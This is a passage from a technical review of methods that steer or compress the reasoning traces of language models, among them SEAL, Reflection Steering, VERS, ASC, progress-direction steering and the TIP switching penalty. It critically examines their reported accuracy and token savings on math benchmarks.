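Several groups have tried to improve on SEAL by removing noise from its vector. One source of noise is the keywords, because a paragraph with "verify" in it may be an ordinary step. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe the problem with a simple model. At each paragraph break that the keywords pick out, the model is really about to reflect or switch approach with some probability p. If it is, its hidden state contains the behavior's direction δ. The difference of means is then approximately

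v ≈ p̄δ + noise

where p̄ is the average of p. When p̄ is small, the noise makes up more of v.

To estimate p, the researchers generated ten new continuations from each of 541 such breaks in traces for 100 problems. The average p was 0.167, and at 54% of the breaks the behavior did not return in any continuation. It returned in at least eight of the ten at only 36 breaks (6.7%). The researchers built a new vector from these 36, where p averages about 0.9.

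By their calculation, this makes the signal 0.9/0.167 ≈ 5.4 times stronger relative to the noise at a single break. But if the noise at different breaks is independent, averaging over 36 breaks instead of 541 makes the average √(541/36) ≈ 3.9 times noisier, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of only about 1.4.

The low values of p also depend on what counts as the behavior. Vitenko ran a similar test on Qwen3-1.7B, but only at breaks just before a paragraph that opens with "Wait", and 96.5% of new continuations started with doubt again. Phrases like "make sure" can appear in any ordinary step, and a new continuation is unlikely to repeat them, so they may account for many of the unstable breaks.

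The filtered vector did better than SEAL's in tests by Zhuang and colleagues. The scores below are for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500. The vector in the "filtered" column also has a small correction that removes information about the question's content.

| Token limit | No steering | SEAL | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 18.2% | 42.6% | 50.4% |
| 4,096 | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Five vectors built from 36 randomly chosen breaks averaged 42.5% at the lower limit, the same as SEAL, so the selection matters. But these runs again used greedy decoding, and the limits are very tight for a model whose unsteered traces averaged 4,526 tokens in Chen and colleagues' greedy runs. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from more traces finishing. The best score, 78.4%, is below the 79.9% that the unsteered model reached with sampling.

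Another approach is to clean the vector geometrically. Manifold Steering, which Huang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, projects the overthinking direction onto a low-dimensional subspace of the model's hidden states. The part of the vector outside this subspace is treated as noise and dropped. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, begin with a projection of this kind and then remove what reflective and non-reflective states have in common. Let μ be the mean of all the labeled hidden states, scaled to length 1, and d̃ the projected difference of means. The new direction is

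d = d̃ − (d̃·μ)μ

again scaled to length 1. During generation, their method shrinks the part of each hidden state that lies along d:

h' = h − (1 − α)(h·d)d

Setting α = 1 leaves h unchanged, and setting α = 0 removes its component along d. The researchers use α = 0.7, which removes 30% of that component. For example, if d = (0.8, 0.6) and h = (3, 1), the component h·d falls from 3 to 2.1, and the result is h' = (2.28, 0.46).

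This is Zhu and colleagues' rule with a negative strength. Hu and colleagues prefer it to adding a fixed vector because it hardly changes a state with little reflection. But d is perpendicular to the mean state, so the component along d should be positive on average for reflective states and negative for non-reflective ones. Shrinking that component then also moves the non-reflective states towards reflection, as with the earlier rule.

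Steering at every layer can also do damage, because most changes to a hidden state grow as they pass through later layers. The researchers therefore tested each layer separately on 20 problems and kept only those where stronger steering steadily reduced reflection words and never caused the text to collapse into repetition. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 14 of 44 layers passed. The table shows percent accuracy without and with steering.

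| Model | MATH-500 | Tokens saved | GPQA Diamond | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6 → 93.2 | 6.6% | 57.6 → 56.1 | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.1 → 94.9 | 21.8% | 71.9 → 70.4 | 21.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 75.6 → 74.8 | 26.4% | 65.2 → 63.1 | 15.8% |

The MATH-500 scores for QwQ-32B look wrong, since Chen and colleagues measured 91.1% for the unsteered model, so I would give that row little weight. The result for Qwen3-30B-A3B is more reliable. Hu and colleagues used 150 of the MATH-500 problems to build the direction, and on the other 350 the method saved 23.4% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. They then fixed all settings and tested the method on 500 new problems, where it saved 21.0% of tokens and lost 0.6 points of accuracy. The uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than one point, as their own criterion required.

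Their tests on GPQA show how easily steering can cut useful reasoning while saving tokens. Without the step that removes μ, the method saved 43.4% of tokens instead of 20.9%, but accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%. Steering all candidate layers saved hardly any more tokens and lowered accuracy to 66.7%.

CREST instead intervenes on individual attention heads. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the method, which identifies heads associated with cognitive behaviors and changes their hidden representations during generation. When Hu and colleagues ran CREST on Qwen3-30B-A3B, it made MATH-500 traces 8.0% longer. On GPQA, it used 3.4% fewer tokens but scored 3.4 points lower. Hu and colleagues used CREST's default settings but calibrated their own method for this model, so the comparison is weak evidence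 of how well a tuned version of CREST would do.

### A direction from edited explanations

All the methods above need many labeled examples, but Vitenko obtained a steering vector from a single trace by editing text. This requires a natural language autoencoder, which pairs a verbalizer that turns a hidden state into a written description with a reconstructor that turns a description back into a hidden state. Vitenko trained such a pair for layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B.

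The method, VERS (Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer), has these steps:

1. Take a correct trace and find the paragraph breaks that come just before a doubt marker such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "But". The trace that Vitenko used, for an AIME 2025 problem, has 35 of them.
2. Let the verbalizer describe the hidden state at each break. The last paragraph of a description predicts what text comes next, for example "So why is this happening?"
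3. Replace this last paragraph with a fixed text which predicts that the derivation will continue, with a sentence like "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows."
4. Let the reconstructor turn both versions into hidden states, and subtract the original from the edited one.
5. Scale the 35 differences to length 1, average them, and scale the result to length 1. This is the steering vector N.

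Like SEAL, VERS steers at paragraph breaks, starting after the first 256 tokens:

h' = h + α|h|N

For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, α is 1, so the added vector is as long as the hidden state. If the two were perpendicular, adding the vector would rotate the state by 45 degrees. As a control, Vitenko tried three random vectors of the same length. On easy GSM8K questions, these vectors either left output length unchanged or increased it by up to 19%.

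A smaller test checked whether an edit has the effect its text describes. At breaks where the model was about to write "Wait", adding the edited difference once, at a quarter of the strength, reduced the share of continuations that started with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector reduced it to 94.1%. Before ordinary paragraphs, an edit that predicted doubt raised the share from 8.8% to 35.1%.

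It is less clear that the descriptions themselves are needed. The reconstructed states capture 63% of the variance on web and chat text but only 30% on reasoning traces. Vitenko also did not test whether feeding handwritten texts about checking and continuing directly into the reconstructor would give a similar vector.

On the full GSM8K test, VERS saved 45.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On MATH-500, it saved 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points, while an ordinary difference-of-means vector computed from 297 traces saved 20.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.45 points. VERS saved more tokens on MATH-500 but also lost more accuracy, so the larger saving doesn't make it the better method.

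VERS removed about 89% of doubt paragraphs on MATH-500, but this count relies on English marker words. On competition problems, the steered 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts, and the count excludes any doubt expressed in Chinese. It also excludes checks that contain no marker word. In one problem about the area of an ellipse, steering at half strength removed every doubt paragraph, but the model still checked its result geometrically.

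Fewer doubt words don't guarantee shorter traces either. Vitenko steered with each vector strongly enough to remove about 90% of doubt paragraphs. N shortened the median trace by 55%, but the difference-of-means vector shortened it by only 27%.

### Losses on harder problems

To use N in larger models, Vitenko ran the same texts through the small model and each larger one. He used the paired hidden states to fit a linear map that translates vectors from the small model's space into the larger model's, then tuned the strength for each model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, and the tokens saved on 400 MATH problems and on 128 competition problems from AIME and two other contests.

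| Model | MATH problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.1 (30.2% saved) | −7.0 (14.1% saved) |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.1 (31.9%) | −3.2 (11.1%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.6 (30.2%) | −5.4 (11.6%) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | −0.8 (35.1%) | −5.6 (22.5%) |

The direction transfers well, cutting tokens about as much in the largest model as in the one it came from. Random vectors sent through the same maps made outputs longer. But the three larger models already solve 98 to 99% of these MATH problems, and apparently don't need many of their checks. On the competition problems, all four models lose accuracy, and the largest falls from 83.4% to about 77.8%, giving a third more wrong answers.

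The same pattern appears within MATH-500. From the easiest level to the hardest, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy changed by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points. The hardest level also had the smallest token saving, 24.8%.

SEAL has the same weakness in Vitenko's tests on the competition problems. It saved 3.7% of tokens and lost 4.3 points of accuracy in Qwen3-1.7B, and saved 6.3% and lost 2.1 points in Qwen3-8B, although the interval for the second loss includes zero. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA, Reflection Steering saved 10 to 21% and lost 1.5 to 2.1 points. Steering can therefore still save tokens on hard problems, but the savings are mostly smaller and come with lower accuracy. Vitenko could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points for any configuration tested on the competition problems.

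One of SEAL's original results seems to contradict this. On the two hardest levels of MATH-500, Chen and colleagues report a gain of 14.1 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than on the test as a whole. This result also comes from greedy decoding, and longer traces give a model more chances to get stuck in a loop. The strongest model in the same experiment, QwQ-32B-Preview, lost 1.1 points on these levels.

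The simplest explanation for the losses is that more of the model's checks are necessary on hard problems. Steering may also do harm in other ways, such as making the model switch into Chinese, and Vitenko's tests do not separate these causes. Excessive strength alone does not seem to explain the losses, because halving the strength only reduced the 1.7-billion-parameter model's loss on the competition problems from 7.0 points to 5.6.

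### Steering only the unneeded checks

If the losses come from removing useful checks, a better method would keep those checks. Vitenko first measured how common they are. In 1,000 traces of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH training problems, he forced the model to answer just before each doubt paragraph and again up to four paragraphs later.

| Forced answer before and after | Share of 43,539 cases |
|---|---|
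| Wrong, then right | 1.8% |
| Right, then wrong | 1.2% |
| Right both times | 41.4% |
| Wrong both times | 55.6% |

Few checks correct an answer within four paragraphs, and nearly as many make a correct answer wrong. The others may still help by preventing a later mistake or preparing a later correction. Another experiment used questions, mostly from GSM8K, about half of which the model solves. Vitenko let the model reason until it gave the same forced answer four times in a row. Returning this answer gave 39.5% accuracy, while letting the model continue gave 53.2%. Continuing with VERS gave 53.0% and took only 588 further tokens instead of 2,388. On such questions, much of the later reasoning can be compressed, but removing it all would substantially lower accuracy.

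The hidden states contain information about which checks will help. A probe that reads the state at each paragraph break predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether a repairing check was about to start. Whenever the probe's score was in roughly the top 10%, Vitenko skipped steering at that break and the next three. A control skipped about as many breaks at random.

| On 400 hard MATH problems | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
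|---|---|---|
| Skipping where the probe fires | 86.75% | 20.1% |
| Skipping at random | 87.75% | 29.5% |

The gate saved fewer tokens and did not protect accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.84, but only about 0.5% of breaks come before a repairing check. In unsteered traces, the gate catches 36.6% of these and fires at 10% of all breaks, so only about 1.9% of its firings are correct (0.5% × 36.6% / 10%, calculated with unrounded rates). It preserved twice as many repairing checks as random skipping (0.48 per trace compared with 0.24), but it also let through more checks on answers that were already right (7.6 per trace compared with 2.9).

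Vitenko also tried to make the vector itself selective by building it only from checks that left a correct answer unchanged. This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 with one built only from checks that repaired an answer. On hard MATH problems it lost 3.7 points, while N lost 3.3. A probe can distinguish useful checks from useless ones fairly well, but their average directions are nearly the same, so adding either vector suppresses both kinds of check.

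## Experiments on the length of thinking itself

Steering a model away from doubt requires text labeled as doubt, usually by keyword. Several groups have instead built steering directions from length, by contrasting short traces with long ones, late tokens with early ones, or hard questions with easy ones. Their experiments raise the question of whether a model has an internal setting for length or its traces run long only because it keeps checking its work.

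### Contrasting short and long traces

Activation-Steered Compression (ASC) uses pairs of long and short solutions to the same problem. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) had the reasoning model write its usual trace for each of 50 problems, then had GPT-4o solve the same problems with as little English as possible. For a problem about adding three polynomials, the reasoning model's trace takes 603 tokens and redoes the whole calculation after reaching the answer, while GPT-4o's solution takes 251 tokens and is almost entirely formulas.

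The researchers ran both solutions through the reasoning model, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each, and averaged the differences:

v = mean of (h after the short solution − h after the long solution)

ASC adds γv at one layer for each generated token, where γ is the steering strength. The table shows percent accuracy without and with ASC, and the tokens saved.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
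|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.8 → 89.0 (61% saved) | 88.6 → 88.6 (50%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.2 → 89.2 (34%) | 89.1 → 89.3 (67%) |
| QwQ-32B | 93.8 → 94.2 (51%) | 96.5 → 96.4 (46%) |

These savings are much larger than SEAL's, but the paper's direct comparison with SEAL is weak. The accuracies it lists for SEAL on the 7-billion-parameter model exactly match Chen and colleagues' results with greedy decoding, whereas the ASC runs used sampling. The paper also reports that the Llama model ran up to 2.73 times as fast on MATH-500, although saving 34% of tokens should make it only about 1.5 times as fast. The speed-up would fit the Qwen model better, since its traces shrank by a factor of 2.6. A prompt alone, limiting each reasoning step to five words, cut the Qwen model's traces from 3,984 tokens to 1,852, with 88.2% accuracy, while ASC cut them to 1,543.

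The direction carries over between test sets. The vectors from MATH-500 and GSM8K have a cosine similarity of 0.92, and the GSM8K vector shortens MATH-500 traces to 1,631 tokens with 88.8% accuracy. It is less clear what the direction represents, because the short solutions differ from the long ones in length, use of formulas and amount of checking, and were written by a different model, GPT-4o.

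Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title. It optimizes a single vector on 100 pairs instead of averaging differences, and limits how far the model's output probabilities may move. They report that this shortens reasoning by up to 69.4% on five test sets while maintaining accuracy. None of the five is a competition set like AIME, where steering away from doubt reduced accuracy the most. Because the new vector is optimized, it may also act through a dormant direction.

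In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model write both members of each pair. They had noticed that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 100 shortest responses on MATH-500, averaging 263 tokens, consistently began with words like "To" or "First", while the 100 longest, averaging 24,389 tokens, began with "Okay" or "Alright". This could simply reflect the difficulty of the problems, so they forced every trace to begin with "To". Averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, the traces became 5.4 times shorter in the 7-billion-parameter model, which kept 60% of its original accuracy, and 3.3 times shorter in the 32-billion-parameter model, which kept 68%.

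To get a vector that gives finer control, Lin and colleagues collected fast and slow responses to problems from the MATH training set and kept only the opening of each. They took the difference between the hidden states at the ends of the two openings, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA first subtracts the average, which would remove the difference between fast and slow. They therefore reversed half of the differences to make the fast–slow axis the main source of variation.

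The researchers steered four reasoning models at every token with a vector that speeds up or slows down their reasoning. Speeding up shortened the traces and lowered accuracy, but the steered traces scored 8.2 to 11.4 points higher than ordinary traces cut off at the same length to force an answer. Slowing down raised accuracy most at a strength of −4, by 1.5 points over the unsteered models, compared with 0.5 points at −2 and 1.2 at −6. The vector also changed how much the models checked their work, as they went straight through the derivation at the fast end and validated and backtracked more at the slow end.

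Lin and colleagues also varied the speed within a trace. They estimated the difficulty of each stretch from how much the early layers' next-word predictions differed from the final prediction, then sped up easy stretches and slowed down hard ones. On average, this raised accuracy by 1.3% and reduced token use by 8.6%. ASC reduced token use much more, but on easier tests.

Even one pair of examples can produce a usable vector. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) built one from a long and a short line of reasoning for a single problem, and used it to lengthen or shorten R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning on GSM8K while maintaining accuracy.

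### How ASC bounds the steering strength

Most studies choose the steering strength by trial and error. The first version of ASC calculates it from a limit on how much steering may change the model's next prediction. A model's last step produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. If steering changes the logits by Δz, the KL divergence between the original and the steered probabilities is at most ¼|Δz|².

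The next step is to relate Δz to γ. For a small push, the logits move by about γa, where a measures how sensitive they are to the steering direction. For larger pushes this sensitivity changes, at a rate of at most L, and the bound becomes

KL ≤ ¼(γa + ½Lγ²)²

The researchers cap the divergence at ε = 0.001 and solve approximately for the largest γ within that limit. If L is negligible, γ = 2√ε / a.

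With ε = 0.001, this lets the logits move by a total distance of about 0.063, so the odds between any two tokens, such as "Wait" and "So", can change by no more than about 9%. This bound covers a push on one hidden state. ASC can still remove more than half of a trace because it pushes at every token, and small shifts in thousands of choices add up to a different text.

The guarantee has another gap because the researchers estimate a as the median over 50 hidden states, and the logits are more sensitive than this estimate at about half of those states. The formula still gives a sensible value in practice. When the researchers increased γ step by step on MATH-500, accuracy began to fall at about the strength the formula gave.

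### Steering along a progress direction

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, looked for a direction that tracks how far a trace has come. They labeled each token with its relative position, so that token 250 in a trace of 1,000 tokens gets 0.25. Then they fitted a vector θ whose dot product with the hidden state in the last layer predicts this label:

predicted progress = θ·h

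The researchers trained linear probes to predict how far R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B had progressed through a reasoning trace. A small neural network predicted progress no better. Relative position depends on the trace's final length, which is unknown until the trace ends, so the researchers conclude that the models keep an internal estimate of their progress. A simpler explanation is that different parts of a trace contain different text. Traces tend to open by restating the problem and close by stating an answer, and a probe could learn to tell these passages apart.

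The predictions also change when the model checks its work. Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "again" lower predicted progress, while "right", "so" and "okay" raise it. In one counting problem, predicted progress rises until the model has found a solution, then drops at token 665, where the model starts solving the problem again by another method.

To make the models finish sooner, Eisenstadt and colleagues add αθ to the last hidden state, which raises predicted progress by α|θ|². In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B uses 1,872 tokens to find the ninth Fibonacci number, because it confirms its answer of 34 with a second formula and then lists the numbers again. With steering, it reaches 34 in 293 tokens.

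They tested the method under tight token limits. The table shows how many of 420 MATH-500 problems R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered correctly, with the number of wrong answers in parentheses. The model did not answer the remaining problems within the limit.

| Token limit | No steering | Steering (α = 100) | Prompt asking for brevity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 36 (2) | 100 (6) | 53 (6) | 148 (12) |
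| 1,024 | 154 (2) | 201 (12) | 211 (3) | 256 (34) |
| 2,048 | 278 (2) | 284 (12) | 316 (5) | 300 (37) |

At 512 tokens, steering nearly triples the number of correct answers because many more traces finish within the limit. At 2,048 tokens, the gain almost disappears, and adding steering to the prompt lowers correct answers from 316 to 300. Wrong answers in this table rise from 2 to 12 with steering alone, and from 5 to 37 when steering is added to the prompt, although the paper states that errors do not increase. For the Llama model at 2,048 tokens, steering lowers the number of correct answers with or without the prompt. These token limits are all far below what the models normally use, so the experiment doesn't show how steering affects accuracy when the model has room to finish.

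Eisenstadt and colleagues found that stronger steering consistently gave shorter traces, and they take this as evidence that the progress estimate is an active control signal inside the model. Their choice of layer makes that hard to accept. They push after the last attention step, where little remains except the conversion into logits. If U is the matrix that does this conversion, the new logits are

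U(h + αθ) = Uh + αUθ

Apart from a possible rescaling, αUθ is the same at every token of every trace, so the method simply adds a fixed positive or negative amount to the logit of each token in the vocabulary. This can shorten traces by making "Wait" less likely or the end-of-thinking marker more likely, whether or not the model uses its progress estimate. The values in Uθ would show which tokens become more or less likely. Steering along a progress direction in a middle layer would better test whether the model uses the estimate, because later layers could then respond to the change.

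### Predicting length from the question

If a model plans how long to think, the plan might be readable before the thinking begins. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, recorded the hidden state at the marker that opens the trace, when the model has read the question but written nothing. They trained linear probes on this state to predict the number of reasoning tokens for problems from MATH. On held-out problems, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 in R1-Distill models of several sizes and in QwQ-32B. Predictions from later layers were better.

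The researchers then built steering vectors from the difficulty labels in MATH. For each level from 2 to 5, they subtracted the mean hidden state for level 1 from the mean for that level. The four vectors have cosine similarities of about 0.99, partly because the researchers subtracted the same mean each time. Their lengths increase with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model uses on harder problems.

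Adding the average of these vectors made traces longer, and subtracting it made them shorter, while the text after the trace stayed about the same length. Shorter reasoning generally meant lower accuracy, but on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on the easiest MATH-500 problems, the models could write far fewer reasoning tokens without losing accuracy.

Moderate steering toward longer thinking raised the scores of five models by 0.1 to 0.6 points on MATH-500 and by 1.3 to 5.8 points on AIME 2024. The largest gain, from 61.3% to 67.1% in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, amounts to fewer than two of the 30 AIME problems. But the larger gains on AIME are consistent with results from other methods, which lose accuracy on competition problems when they shorten traces. Stronger steering brought no further improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy.

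Sheng and colleagues also found that subtracting the vector raises the logit of the end-of-thinking marker, and adding it lowers that logit. This logit changes much more than those of randomly chosen tokens or the marker that ends the whole text. They report that the vector also changes the logits of reasoning-related words, so it may affect how often the model checks its work as well as when it stops thinking.

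These results show that the hidden state contains information about length before the trace begins, but they don't show that the model has planned a length. Hard problems take longer, so a probe that detects difficulty will also predict length. The steering vector comes from difficulty labels, so adding it may simply make the model treat a problem as harder. Sheng and colleagues also tested their probe on everyday questions altered by an attack that makes models overthink. The probe predicted longer reasoning for the altered versions, but the attack may also make the task look harder.

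### Editing weights and training on short traces

Steering must be applied every time the model runs, whereas editing the weights makes the effect permanent. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) edited weights in *ThinkEdit* after finding that R1-Distill models sometimes reason too briefly and abstractly, which lowers accuracy. They identified linear directions for reasoning length and a small set of attention heads that contribute strongly to short reasoning. Removing the short-reasoning component from these heads' output weights changed 0.1% of the model's parameters and raised accuracy by 5.44% on the cases with short reasoning and by 2.43% overall.

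Unlike the other length experiments, ThinkEdit removes something the heads produce in ordinary runs. This reduces the problem of short reasoning, which suggests that the model normally uses the direction, at least when it writes unusually short traces.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used steering in *S3-CoT* only to produce training data. To get a length direction, they added a request for either long or short reasoning to each question, recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and averaged the differences between the long and short versions. Steering weakly or at only a few layers hardly shortened the traces, while steering too strongly made the models repeat themselves. For the reasoning models, the researchers settled on 15 consecutive layers and three strengths.

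They generated traces of different lengths for GSM8K problems and kept the traces with correct answers. They also tried a filter that needs no answer key and keeps a problem only if the model gives the same answer at every length. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this filter kept 5,655 of 6,838 samples, and 99.88% of these were correct. The accuracy is this high partly because the filter discards problems on which the model was inconsistent, which are probably the harder ones.

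Du and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own traces, using one prompt for the shortened reasoning and another for the original. They started with traces 90 to 100% of the original length and added shorter ones step by step, because training only on the shortest traces substantially lowered accuracy. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training with the answer key, and the tokens saved.

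| Test set | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.3 → 91.2 (31% saved) | 96.0 → 94.8 (32%) |
| MATH | 92.3 → 92.0 (34%) | 93.0 → 92.3 (26%) |
| AMC 2023 | 90.8 → 90.8 (8%) | 99.2 → 100.0 (16%) |
| AIME 2024 | 51.1 → 51.1 (13%) | 82.2 → 76.7 (18%) |

AMC is an easier competition from the same series as AIME. The savings are again mostly smaller on the harder sets, where the original traces are also much longer. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still generates over 12,000 tokens on AIME. Qwen3-4B loses 5.6 points on AIME, which could partly be chance, since there were only three attempts per problem.

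Reinforcement learning shortened traces more than S3-CoT did. A model that other researchers had trained with a reward for brevity averaged 80.9% accuracy on these four sets with 2,880 tokens, while the S3-CoT version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 81.3% with 5,487. Du and colleagues suspect that the competing model had trained on problems similar to the test problems. The gap in length was smaller on three medical test sets, where the competing model saved 35% of tokens and S3-CoT saved 20%, with similar accuracy. S3-CoT needs much less computing power, so it may still be useful as a first step before reinforcement learning.

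### Does a model set its length?

A model could have predictable, steerable trace lengths without representing length at all. Suppose that after each answer proposal it stops with probability q and otherwise rechecks. It will then make 1/q proposals on average. If the first answer takes 1,000 tokens and every recheck takes 300, the expected length is

1,000 + 300·(1/q − 1)

This gives five proposals and 2,200 tokens for an easy question with q = 1/5, and nine proposals and 3,400 tokens for a harder one with q = 1/9. These proposal counts match the range Cheng and colleagues measured. Although the model stores no target length, a probe that reads difficulty from the question would predict these lengths well, and steering that changes q would lengthen or shorten the traces.

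Most of the evidence links the length of thinking to checking. Predicted progress drops when a model starts to recheck, and slowing a model down makes it check more. But the number of checks can't fully explain the length of a trace. Vitenko found that two vectors could remove about the same share of doubt paragraphs but shorten traces by very different amounts. Some of the difference may come from checks that contain no doubt word, but models can also save tokens by writing each step more briefly, as in the short solutions used to build ASC's vector.

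To test whether a model has a target length for its reasoning, a researcher could insert 500 tokens of correct but unnecessary work into a trace and let the model continue. A model with a target length should write less afterward to compensate, while one that stops after enough checks should produce a trace about 500 tokens longer. The padding would have to avoid proposed answers and words that express doubt, since these could affect when the model stops.

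This experiment needs a model known to follow a length target, to show that the test can detect one. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained such a model, *L1*, by reinforcement learning. Its prompt states a length, and the training rewards both correct answers and keeping to that length. If L1 compensates for the padding and an ordinary reasoning model does not, the ordinary model probably has no such target.

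Steering could separate length from checking more directly. A researcher could remove a length vector's overlap with a reflection vector from the same layer, just as one could separate backtracking from uncertainty. The researcher could then add the remaining vector and count the checks and the tokens between them. If traces became shorter while the number of checks stayed the same, the model could write shorter traces without checking less, and the researcher could tell from the token counts whether its steps had become shorter. If the remaining vector had no effect on length, the original one probably worked through reflection.

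Probes for planning need a similar control. The hidden state before a trace begins is the same every time the model answers a given question, so it can't explain why one attempt runs three times as long as another. It could still encode more than the question's difficulty. A researcher could test this by comparing questions that the model solves equally often and checking whether the probe still predicts which ones get longer traces.

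## Studies of models that abandon ideas too early

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* for leaving promising approaches too early, and argued that it contributes to many wrong answers on hard problems. If they are right, some models should become more accurate when they switch approach less often. But switching can also get a model out of a dead end, so a method that prevents switches needs some way to distinguish premature switches from useful ones.

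### Good ideas in wrong answers

Wang and colleagues studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, GPQA Diamond and the hardest level of MATH-500. To divide traces into thoughts, they read QwQ's responses and collected expressions that can mark a change of approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find these expressions in every trace and classify each one as a real change or only a habit of style. A thought in this study is all the text between two real changes, so it can include calculations and checks.

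On AIME 2024, wrong answers used 225% more tokens on average than correct ones and contained 418% more switches. As with the similar comparison behind SEAL, this doesn't show that switching causes errors. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the abandoned thoughts could have worked. They gave two R1-Distill models each thought, along with the problem and its correct answer, and asked the models to rate, out of 2, their confidence that they could solve the problem from there. A thought counted as correct if either model gave a 2. By this measure, over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought, often among the first few.

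That figure is probably too high. When the two models judged 90 final thoughts whose outcome was known, they wrongly accepted 18% of the 55 incorrect ones. If such errors were independent, a trace with six incorrect thoughts would have a 1 − 0.82⁶ ≈ 70% chance of containing at least one that the models accept. QwQ's AIME traces contain about 16 switching words on average. The errors must be rarer or more clustered than this, because otherwise nearly every long trace would contain an accepted thought.

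### The underthinking score

The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong answer comes after the first correct thought:

U = (1/N) · Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ)

N is the number of wrong answers, Tᵢ is the length of answer i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. An answer without a correct thought adds 0, since the model had no good idea to abandon.

For example, suppose a model gives three wrong answers. The first has 8,000 tokens and its first correct thought ends at token 2,000, so its value is 0.75. The second has 5,000 tokens and its first correct thought ends at token 4,000, so its value is 0.2. The third has no correct thought, so its value is 0. The score is the average, (0.75 + 0.2 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.32. In a real QwQ trace, the first correct thought ended at token 411 of 7,681, for a value of 0.946.

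Underthinking scores are hard to compare between models because each model is scored only on the problems it gets wrong. A stronger model gets fewer problems wrong, and those problems are harder. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than QwQ-32B-Preview on both AIME 2024 and the hardest MATH-500 problems, but its underthinking score was lower on AIME 2024 (37.0% to 65.0%) and higher on the MATH-500 problems (65.4% to 58.2%).

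### A penalty on switching words

To make models stay with a thought for longer, Wang and colleagues lowered the logits of switching words. Their thought-switching penalty, TIP, has two parameters, a strength α and a duration β:

z' = z − α for switching words in the first β tokens of a thought

All other logits stay the same. The researchers chose α = 3 and β = 600 using the AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. Subtracting 3 from a word's logit divides its odds by e³ ≈ 20, so a 50% probability of "Alternatively" drops to about 5%. The table shows percent accuracy and the number of switching words per response, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

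| Model and test set | Accuracy | Switching words |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 level 5 | 83.1 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6 → 59.1 | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 → 44.1 | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 → 64.1 | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 → 74.8 | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose every time, but not in step with the reduction in switching. The largest gain, 5.8 points, came with the smallest reduction.

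Wang and colleagues also report a version of the underthinking score that counts correct answers as 0. For QwQ on AIME 2024, this score fell from 40.6% to 35.8%, mostly because more answers were correct. Dividing it by the share of wrong answers gives 65.8% before and 64.0% after, so in wrong answers, the portion of the trace that came after the first good idea changed little.

### When is a switch a mistake?

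Suppose that a model would solve a problem 30% of the time if it stayed with its current thought and 50% of the time if it switched. The thought is promising, because it can lead to the correct answer, but the model should still switch. A switch lowers accuracy only if

P(correct if the model stays) > P(correct if the model switches)

Wang and colleagues' test for correct thoughts assesses the thought a model abandons, but not the one it switches to. Their penalty on switching depends only on how long the current thought has lasted, so it discourages leaving a dead end as much as leaving a good idea. Later methods use other signals to decide which switches to prevent.

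### Sending the model back

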